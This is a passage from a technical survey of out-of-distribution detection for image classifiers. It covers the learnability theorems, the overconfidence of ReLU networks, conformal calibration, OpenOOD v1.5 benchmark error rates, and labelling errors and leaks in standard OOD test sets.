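Detection is not learnable if the domain space contains every possible domain, unless all the rules in H flag the same inputs. Fang and colleagues' proof requires only one point where both ID and OOD inputs fall. If π is the probability that an input at that point is OOD, accepting it has a risk of π and flagging it has a risk of 1 − π. The lowest possible risk is the smaller of the two, which is zero when π is 0 or 1 and one half when π is one half. The training data are the same for every π, so the learner's choice cannot depend on π, and its risk is therefore linear in π. If that risk were near zero at both π = 0 and π = 1, it would also be near zero at π = one half, which is impossible because no rule has a risk below one half there.

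The argument also applies to the Gaussian example, where ID and OOD inputs overlap everywhere. When OOD inputs follow N(2, 1), the rule with the lowest risk flags inputs above

1 + ½ log[(1 − π)/π].

This threshold is 1 if half of all inputs are OOD. If 1% are OOD, it is 3.30, and the rule misses 90% of them. A designer who knows both densities still needs to know π to find this threshold, so detection is not learnable in Fang and colleagues' sense. Detection can still be useful when it is not learnable in this sense, since the detector with 5% false alarms catches 64% of OOD inputs.

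AUROC does not depend on π, so Fang and colleagues use another argument for it. Suppose that half of the ID inputs fall at point A and half at point B, and that all OOD inputs fall at one of these points. If they fall at A, the best ranking scores A below B and has an AUROC of 75%, while the opposite ranking has 25%. If they fall at B, the figures are reversed. A learner cannot tell from the training data which case applies, just as it cannot tell the direction in the more complex Gaussian example. Every ranking has an average AUROC of 50% over the two cases.

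### Disjoint supports and VC dimension

The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can fall. If the ID and OOD supports do not overlap, a perfect rule exists, but H may not contain it. In ordinary classification, learning is possible if H has a finite VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. For example, rules that accept a single interval of the number line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can accept or flag any two points in all four combinations but cannot accept the outer two of three points while flagging the middle one.

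A finite VC dimension does not make OOD detection learnable. Suppose a detector accepts inputs within an interval, ID inputs fall equally often at 1 and 3, and all OOD inputs fall at 2. If π is the proportion of inputs that are OOD, an interval covering all three points has risk π, and one covering only a single ID point has risk (1 − π)/2. The better choice depends on π, which the learner does not know. Fang and colleagues generalise this to any H with a finite VC dimension, provided that its rules can accept arbitrarily many points and that every point is flagged by some rule. Given enough points, some division of them into ID and OOD matches no rule in H, and the learner fails on a domain built from this division.

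Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under stronger conditions. For example, if the ID and OOD supports are disjoint and the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough fully connected network is sufficient, even if the detector only thresholds the network's softmax or energy score. Digital images meet the second requirement, but there are too many possible images for this to help much. A 32 × 32 image with three colour values from 0 to 255 per pixel can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. In the proof for a single training class, the learner accepts an input only if it is identical to a training example. With photographs, this learner would flag nearly every new ID image as OOD.

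Other conditions restrict the distributions. If the ID distribution is one of a finite list, a learner can eventually identify it from the training data. Detection is then learnable if, for each distribution on the list, H contains a rule that is close to the best both on its ID inputs and on inputs from every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Detection is also learnable if H is not too complex and contains a perfect rule, and an even mixture of ID and OOD inputs fills a known region with a density between fixed bounds. Any part of the region without ID inputs must then contain OOD inputs, which supplies the missing information about q and lets a learner choose the rule that accepts the training examples and as little else as possible.

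### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Fang and colleagues' definition requires the same bound ε(n) for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and also study a weaker, non-uniform kind. Uniform learnability makes it possible to calculate in advance how many examples a given accuracy requires, while in the non-uniform case that number can depend on the domain, so the learner keeps drawing examples until it has enough.

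Disjoint supports are not sufficient even for non-uniform learning. Suppose that nearly all ID inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, except for a tiny gap, and that all OOD inputs fall at one point inside the gap. If the gap is narrow enough, the training examples almost certainly won't reveal where it is. A learner that rarely misses OOD inputs must then flag most of the interval, which causes false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for every learner there is a domain in which its expected risk is at least π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are OOD. If 1% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.99%, so in the worst case a detector is at best slightly better than accepting every input, which has a risk of 1%.

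Each rule that solves one of these domains accepts the whole interval except for one point, and the set of these rules has a VC dimension of only 1. The example refutes a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' paper that detection is learnable if H has a finite VC dimension and contains, for each domain, a rule close to the best on both ID and OOD inputs.

Detection becomes learnable if the ID and OOD supports are more than a known distance τ apart. The learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts any input inside a ball. No ball reaches an OOD input, so there are no misses, and false alarms become rarer as the balls fill the ID region. If the ID region also has a known maximum diameter R, the learner can calculate how many examples are enough. The calculation divides the region into small cubes and requires an example in every cube that holds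 a noticeable share of ID inputs. With ten features and R = 10τ, its bound on the number of cubes is about 10¹⁸. Without a maximum diameter, no fixed number of examples is enough, because the ID inputs could form more separate clusters than the sample can cover.

This learner is close to Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and no normalisation. But its guarantee against misses depends on knowing τ, a fact about outliers. In practice, designers set the radius to give a chosen false-alarm rate, so it may be larger than the gap.

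Garov and Chaudhuri show that the gap is unnecessary if one of the densities is smooth. They assume disjoint supports and require either the ID or the OOD density f to be Hölder continuous, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is the smooth one, it is zero at each training example and close to zero nearby, so a small ball around the example contains few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth, few ID inputs lie near the OOD region, so the learner accepts only the cubes that contain many training examples. The result covers some near-OOD problems, whose feasibility Fang and colleagues had left open.

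The ID region may also be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The learner can then accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region containing them, without any misses. But if most ID inputs lie on a circle, the hull of a finite sample touches the circle only at the examples and excludes nearly all new ID inputs. Requiring the ID inputs to have a density rules this out, because the boundary then has zero probability.

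| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a Hölder continuous density | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
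| The same, and ID inputs have a density | Possible | Not guaranteed, even with a known maximum diameter |

### Confidence far from the training data

These theorems concern what any learner could do, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about a common type of network, one built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

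Now multiply an input x by a growing number t. Beyond some value of t, the point tx stays in one region for good, and the logit of class c there is

ℓ_c(tx) = t(v_c · x) + a_c,

where the region determines the weights v_c and the constant a_c. The class with the largest slope v_c · x pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For a two-class network with slopes of 0.2 and 0.1 and equal constants, the confidence is 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. This happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region. Dividing all logits by a constant, which is one of the adjustments in ODIN, only delays it.

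The logits of a radial basis function network are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so the network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

The energy score can flag some of these distant inputs, so Hein and colleagues go too far in concluding that techniques based on the classifier's output cannot identify them as OOD. If the largest slope is negative, all the logits and the energy score fall as t grows, and the detector eventually flags the input. If the largest slope is positive, the energy score rises without limit and the detector accepts the input. The feature vector also grows with t, so the ordinary Mahalanobis distance becomes large enough to flag the input. Mahalanobis++ can miss it, because it uses only the vector's direction, which converges as t grows.

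Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values have a limited range. Photographs of leaves and flowers have pixel values in the same range, so the theorem does not explain why Shah's leaf classifier was nearly certain about a flower.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about outliers, but it covers only false alarms. The detector compares the score of a new input x with the scores of n held-out ID inputs and computes

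P(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at most S(x)) / (n + 1).

It flags x if P(x) is at most a, the allowed false-alarm rate. If x comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores (ties can only reduce false alarms), so the probability of a false alarm is at most a. With 1,000 held-out images and a = 5%, the threshold is almost the same as the one that flags the lowest 5% of held-out scores, but the expected false-alarm rate is proven to be at most 50/1,001, or 4.995%. A target of 0.5% needs at least 199 held-out images, because with fewer P(x) can never be that small.

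The guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets the designer might have drawn, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. It also requires held-out images that resemble those the system will receive.

The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. If S(x) is a random number unrelated to the image, the false alarm rate is still at most 5%, but the detector misses about 95% of OOD inputs. If S(x) ranks every OOD input above every ID input, the detector misses every OOD input. Calibration on ID scores cannot rule this out, because the same ID scores can occur with any distribution of OOD scores.

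### Worst cases and natural data

An impossibility theorem can be proved by finding a single domain in which the learner fails, even a contrived one where an outlier is hidden in a tiny gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because natural data have favourable properties, or because tests use average cases. They propose studying the average risk over domains as future work. But defining an average requires deciding how likely each kind of outlier is, which is again an assumption about q.

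The positive theorems depend on properties that ID data cannot confirm. For example, photographs of apple leaves do not show how far they are from every other photograph a grower might submit. That distance also depends on what the detector measures. Leaves and flowers may have disjoint supports as pixels but overlapping supports as features of a leaf-disease network, and a detector that uses only those features then faces the overlap problem. Li and colleagues tested for such overlap by training an oracle classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images.

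## Error rates on the standard benchmarks, and errors in the benchmarks

Researchers cannot tell from ID data which assumption about outliers is correct, so they measure error rates on OOD datasets that they choose themselves. The results depend on that choice. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 conference papers and found no consistent pattern, which makes it hard to compare figures across papers. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, standardizes the datasets and the procedure for choosing each method's settings.

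### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark pairs four ID datasets with near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O |
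| ImageNet-1K | The same two | The same three |

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to experiment on. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlapped with the ID classes.

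The benchmark reserves part of each ID test set for validation, 1,000 images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. It also reserves OOD validation images, such as 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for CIFAR-10. Post-hoc methods with adjustable settings use the settings that give the highest AUROC on the validation images. The test excludes the 20 validation classes but includes the rest of Tiny ImageNet, so the validation images can still share the resolution and style of some test outliers.

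The benchmark covers about 40 methods: post-hoc scores, training methods that use only ID data, training methods that use outliers, and data augmentation. On the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, three times for each method. On ImageNet-1K, they mostly used published networks, mainly the larger ResNet-50.

### Near and far error rates

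Zhang and colleagues' paper reports only AUROC for these tests. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) also reports FPR95 for some of the methods. Each cell below gives the near-OOD figure, then the far-OOD figure, in percent. LogitNorm trains the classifier with logit vectors of fixed length to limit overconfidence.

| FPR95, near / far | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
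|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2 / 31.7 | 54.8 / 58.7 | 54.8 / 35.4 |
| Energy score | 61.3 / 41.7 | 55.6 / 56.6 | 60.2 / 34.9 |
| ASH | 86.8 / 79.0 | 65.7 / 59.2 | 64.9 / 27.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 53.7 | 60.2 / 27.3 |
| ViM | 44.8 / 25.1 | 62.6 / 50.7 | 59.2 / 27.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.9 / 25.4 | 55.5 / 52.8 | 54.0 / 32.5 |
| LogitNorm | 29.3 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 53.6 | 56.5 / 26.1 |
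| RankOOD | 31.7 / 21.0 | 52.6 / 47.4 | 50.1 / 27.7 |

The AUROC table adds ImageNet-1K, for which the figures come from ResNet-50.

| AUROC, near / far | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
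| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 74.6 / 91.5 |
| RankOOD | 90.2 / 93.2 | 80.7 / 83.6 | 85.3 / 92.1 | not tested |

Denipitiyage and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. By that definition, maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 would miss 48% of near-OOD images and 32% of far-OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate. But their AUROC figures for the older methods match Zhang and colleagues' to the second decimal, which suggests that they took the results from OpenOOD, where OOD is the positive class. Their FPR95 column may therefore give the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.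 In that case, maximum softmax probability would flag 48% of ID images to catch 95% of near-OOD images. Comparisons between methods within the table hold under either definition.

Near-OOD detection has improved little since the softmax baseline of 2016, except on CIFAR-10. Denipitiyage and colleagues list 11 post-hoc methods, none of which lowers the baseline's FPR95 by more than 0.8 percentage points on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On the far-OOD sets, the best method lowers it by about 8 points. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance lowers near-OOD FPR95 by 14 points.

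Far-OOD images are sometimes harder to detect than near-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, maximum softmax probability has a higher FPR95 on the far-OOD sets (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes) than on the near-OOD sets.

FPR95 also varies more than AUROC between training runs. For maximum softmax probability on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over three runs was 3.9 points for FPR95 and 0.25 points for AUROC. A difference of two or three points in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to chance.

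ODIN shows how much a method's reputation can depend on the test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its FPR95 on near-OOD images is about 76%, much worse than the baseline's 48%. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, tested both on five easier OOD sets, and ODIN again did worse, at 51.6% against 29.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ODIN did slightly better than the baseline, at 54.5% against 57.5%. In Liang and colleagues' original tests, ODIN missed far fewer cropped Tiny ImageNet images than the baseline did. Some of their other test sets consisted of resized images, which Zhang and colleagues exclude because resizing left obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. These artifacts may explain part of ODIN's early success, but not its result on the cropped images.

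### ImageNet and the best recent results

Of the post-hoc methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, ASH has the highest AUROC, at 95.7% on far-OOD images and 78.2% on near-OOD images. Their best near-OOD result, from ASH with AugMix training, was only 82.2%. They found that scores on the two groups rise together, but that near-OOD scores rise more slowly. They suggest that this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested methods on far-OOD datasets.

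More accurate classifiers did not generally detect OOD images better. Two transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but showed no clear advantage in detection. The ranking of the detection methods did change with the classifier. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 55.4% on ResNet-50 and 79.0% on a vision transformer, where the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 80.1%.

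In Denipitiyage and colleagues' table, RankOOD has the lowest near-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 of the methods trained without outliers, 50.1%. (They also call this dataset Tiny ImageNet, which is a different set of 200 classes.) For each predicted class, a classifier tends to rank the remaining classes by logit in a typical order. A picture of a cat, for example, might give "dog" a high logit and "truck" a low one. RankOOD finds this order, trains a network to reproduce it, and scores an input by how far its logits depart from it.

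RankOOD's lead is hard to interpret for two reasons. The method fits the weights in its score by regression on validation images that include OOD examples, so it is not strictly a detector built from ID data alone. Denipitiyage and colleagues also trained their ImageNet-200 network for 300 epochs, while OpenOOD's standard networks were trained for 100, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

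Other recent results use different classifiers or test sets and do not fit into these tables. Müller and Hein, for example, report an FPR95 of 31.3% for Mahalanobis++ on NINCO, but they used a much stronger SwinV2 transformer. Javid and colleagues report that DUO had the best near-OOD average in their own comparison. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes detectors built on generative models, so it includes none comparable to DUO.

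### No single winner

No method leads on all four ID datasets. ASH has the highest near-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 it is 13 points below the softmax baseline. Nearest-neighbour distance is the best post-hoc method for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 but is 5 points below the baseline on ImageNet-1K. A designer therefore cannot assume that a method that ranks well on one benchmark will rank well on another.

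Training methods show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and RotPred (which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated) beat the best post-hoc score by about two AUROC points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, however, LogitNorm's near-OOD AUROC is below the baseline's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these methods need larger networks or longer training on large datasets, but did not test this.

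Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, examined the choice of loss function. They trained ResNet-18 five times with each of four objectives:

- Cross-entropy, the standard loss, raises the probability of the correct class.
- Prototype loss pulls each image's features toward a representative point for its class.
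- Triplet loss makes an image's features closer to those of another image in its class than to those of an image from a different class.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all others in that class's score.

On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC of the four objectives ranged from 87.9% to 88.9%. The differences grew with the number of classes. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy had the highest AUROC, with 83.5% on near-OOD images and 91.2% on far-OOD images, while triplet loss had 74.4% and 84.7%. Triplet loss also reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.7% to 68.1%, perhaps because informative triplets are harder to find among many classes.

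Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most consistent of the four loss functions. Their experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because the detection scores also differed. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used the softmax probabilities or their entropy. A stronger score might change the order. Still, the results show that replacing cross-entropy with one of these common alternatives does not automatically improve detection.

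### Familiar classes in a new style

The standard tests draw their ID images from the same source as the training data, so they leave out covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues include it in what they call the full-spectrum setting. They add three kinds of altered images to the ID test set and require the detector to accept them:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses a sample of 10,000 images.
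- ImageNet-R shows familiar classes in other styles, such as paintings and drawings.
- ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes.

The OOD images stay the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the altered ID images. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points. For maximum softmax probability, near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%.

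These averages still include the unaltered images. Because AUROC is an average over ID images, we can estimate it for the altered ones alone. If they make up about half of the ID test set, the softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC on them is about 2 × 60.8 − 76.0 = 45.6%. The detector would then score a familiar object in a new style as more anomalous than an object from a new class slightly more often than not. A threshold that causes 5% false alarms on ordinary ImageNet photographs would cause many more on these images, although AUROC does not give the exact rate.

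MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and detects outliers within this two-level structure, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum setting was 69.7%, from AugMix training combined with SHE, a score that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class. Augmentation exposes the network to altered versions of familiar images, which may be why it helps on near-OOD images. It gave no clear benefit on far-OOD images.

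Whether these alarms are errors depends on the purpose of the detector. Zhang and colleagues consider them errors, partly because abstaining loses any correct answer the classifier would have given. But the classifier is often wrong on such images. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the standard test set to 54.4% on the enlarged one, which implies about 33% accuracy on the altered images if they make up half of the enlarged set. An alarm can be useful when the classifier would misclassify the image, even if the image belongs to a familiar class.

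### Detecting mistakes and outliers together

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use measures that count an acceptance as correct only if the input is ID and the classifier labels it correctly. Accepting an OOD input or a misclassified ID input is an error, as is rejecting an ID input that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Their system uses two scores, one for OOD detection and one for confidence in the predicted class, and accepts an input only if both exceed their thresholds. They always used maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, combined it with each of the other post-hoc scores, and examined how much the added score helped.

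One of their measures is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly, and the share of all ID inputs that it accepts and labels correctly. The other is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged as the share of ID inputs accepted rises from 0 to 100%. The table shows the baseline alone and then the best result from adding any second score.

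| | F1, near-OOD | F1, far-OOD | Average error rate, near-OOD | Average error rate, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.4% → 67.7% | 57.0% → 59.2% | 20.2% → 19.6% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, DeiT-B transformer | 70.6% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 79.6% | 24.1% → 22.6% | 9.8% → 7.7% |

A specialised score reduced the average error rate by a relative 15% and 21% on far-OOD images, but by only 3% and 6% on near-OOD images. The gains in F1 were small in both cases. Adding a second score cannot worsen Li and colleagues' measures, because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and the second threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. The near-OOD gains were therefore small even under conditions that favour adding a score.

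Used alone, specialised scores often did worse than the baseline, maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K with far-OOD images, replacing the baseline with the energy score lowered F1 from 79.1% to 76.2%. Maximum softmax probability has an advantage in this test because it also tends to be low on ID images that the classifier gets wrong, although a good OOD detector would accept those images.

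Better training helped more on near-OOD images than a second score did. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, combines strong augmentation, an optimiser that favours stable solutions, and averaging of the network's weights over training. With maximum softmax probability as the only score, it raised F1 on CIFAR-100 from 67.4% to 70.7% for near-OOD images and from 57.0% to 61.4% for far-OOD images. Classification accuracy also rose, from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the F1 gain came from fewer mistakes on familiar classes.

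### Familiar objects in the outlier sets

All these error rates are valid only if the images in an OOD set are in fact OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this for ImageNet-1K in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common test sets. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

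| OOD test set | Share of images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a class called "hayfield", while ImageNet has "hay", and the largest group in Species, fungi, mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other errors come from individual pictures. A photograph in the Textures class "striped" may show a zebra, and a picture of a table knife may include a plate. "Zebra" and "plate" are both ImageNet classes. Comparing class names cannot find these errors, so Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and difficult test set requires a person to check each image.

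A detector that correctly accepts such an image gets a miss on its record. If a share c of the "OOD" images are really ID, the measured FPR95 is

(1 − c)m + ca,

where m is the detector's true miss rate and a is the share of the hidden ID images that it accepts. For Species, c is 57%. A perfect detector, with m = 0 and a = 95%, would have a measured FPR95 of 54%.

The errors can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose detector A misses 20% of the true outliers in Species and accepts 95% of the hidden ID images, while detector B misses 30% of the true outliers and recognises only half of the hidden ID images. The measured FPR95 is 63% for A and 41% for B. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example. A vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted its confidence as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 did not recognise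 the pole, and the benchmark counted its rejection of the image as correct.

Removing the in-distribution images from the samples lowered a vision transformer's FPR95 on Species by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Earlier results on these sets had therefore overstated the miss rates and understated the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance.

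Zhang and colleagues repeated the check for their own benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, comparing AUROC on each full dataset with AUROC on the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had verified. For maximum softmax probability, AUROC rose from 75.2% to 84.4% on Species and from 80.6% to 86.0% on Places when only the verified images were used. Zhang and colleagues left both datasets out of their ImageNet benchmarks. They kept SSB-hard, Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O because the differences there were smaller.

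Their case for keeping SSB-hard is weaker than for the others. The average change is small, but the order of the methods changes. On the full set, ASH has an AUROC of 72.9% and the relative Mahalanobis distance has 71.8%. On the verified images, ASH falls to 71.7% and the relative Mahalanobis distance rises to 77.2%. SSB-hard supplies half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K. If only its verified images were used, that average would be 79.7% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 77.6% for ASH, so ASH would lose its lead. The new order is also uncertain, because only 208 images passed the check and each AUROC therefore has a sampling error of about two points. But the published ranking of methods on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K depends partly on images that contain ImageNet objects.

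### Settings tuned on the test outliers

A clean test set can still give misleading results if researchers use it to choose a method's settings. OpenOOD provides separate validation images to prevent this.

Thresholds chosen with one set of outliers can perform well below the best thresholds for another. In their joint study of mistakes and outliers, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as outliers to choose thresholds for maximum softmax probability and ReAct on a CIFAR-100 classifier. When they tested the system with MNIST digits as outliers, F1 was 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for the best thresholds on the test data. With maximum softmax probability alone, the figures were 24.4% and 27.2%.

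Adding ReAct therefore gained 4.7 points with thresholds chosen on the test outliers, but only 1.6 points with thresholds chosen on different outliers. This result comes from a single pair of datasets, so the size of the effect may differ on others. But it suggests that the F1 gains in the main comparison, where the thresholds also came from the test data, are the most a designer would see in use.

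### A trained class labelled as an outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in the OOD test images. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes an error in the ID data. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents from the Tobacco benchmark, which sorts them into types such as memos, forms and résumés. The detector measures how a network's features change when some of its attention heads are switched off, and fits a Gaussian model to the changes for ID documents. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%.

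An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector consistently ranks the OOD inputs as more familiar than the ID ones. Here that ranking was correct, because memos were one of the classes the network had learned. Whoever built the test had chosen memos as the outlier class because they resembled the other classes, but had left the training memos in the set of documents used to fit the detector.

Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen in training, raised AUROC to 93.6%. Retraining the network and refitting the detector without memos raised AUROC on memos to 91.1%. The same error had also affected other detectors, and the correction raised AUROC from 55.5% to 93.7% for Mahalanobis distance and from 63.4% to 92.4% for nearest-neighbour distance. After Balachandran retrained 35 networks, 20 on documents and 15 on newsgroup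 posts, the scores far below chance disappeared.

From this case Balachandran derived a test for similar leaks that does not require retraining the network. It compares two results on the network's features:

1. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the ID inputs from the supposed OOD class, using labels for both. The test requires an AUROC of at least 95%.
2. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors, fitted only to ID inputs, try to detect the same class. The test requires the better of the two to have an AUROC below 65%.

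The linear classifier should do almost perfectly on a class the network was trained on, because the network has learned to separate that class from the others. But if the class is also in the fitting set, an ID-only detector scores it as in-distribution. A new class that is hard to detect should usually be harder for the linear classifier too, because the network never learned to separate it.

To validate the test, Balachandran created 20 leaks in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along with 32 clean cases. The test flagged 18 of the 20 leaks and one of the clean cases. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", on two different networks. The 52 cases came from only four trained networks, so they give less evidence than 52 independent trials would.

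In 20 of the clean cases, Balachandran refitted the detectors without the supposed OOD class, then tested them on that class with the same network. The better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class in the fitting set and between 81% and 100% without it. Refitting the detector this way is therefore a more reliable check than the two fixed thresholds, and it takes much less compute than retraining a network.

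Balachandran then applied the thresholds to 24 pairs of ID and OOD datasets from standard image benchmarks. The test flagged none of the 18 far-OOD pairs and only one pair overall, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which was also the one false alarm in the validation. The linear classifier reached 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%, both just past the thresholds. This pair has no leak, because CIFAR-10 images were never in the fitting set. ID-only detectors do badly on it because the two datasets are so similar.

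This is good evidence that the usual practice of taking outliers from a separate dataset avoids the fitting-set leak. However, all 24 pairs used networks trained on CIFAR, so the audit did not cover ImageNet. The audit also does not show that the benchmarks are free of other errors. STL-10, one of the OOD sets, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images would be ID by the standard that Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to ImageNet. The leak test did not flag STL-10 for either CIFAR-10 network, but a benchmark that uses it as the OOD set for CIFAR-10 would count correct acceptances of those images as misses.

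## Test sets built from hard cases

Even a test set free of labelling errors gives an error rate only for the kinds of outliers it contains. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, misses 1.2% of iNaturalist's plant photographs and 65.0% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k at 5% false alarms, using the best of 21 detectors for each test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues, who report both figures, built Fi-ImageNet-1k from images that people had mistaken for members of ImageNet's classes. Other researchers have collected or made inputs that are hard for different reasons.

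### Close relatives of a training class

Some OOD inputs are hard because they belong to a class closely related to a training class. A Galápagos fur seal, for example, looks much like a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), from *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), has an easy and a hard set of new classes for ImageNet. Its makers chose the classes by their distance from the training classes in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. The hard classes look far more like training classes than the easy ones, but images in both sets contain ImageNet objects, which obscures the difference. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, EVA02-L missed 33.1% of the full hard set and 30.0% of the full easy set. On the few hundred images that people had checked for ImageNet objects, it missed 24.0% of the hard images and 7.3% of the easy ones.

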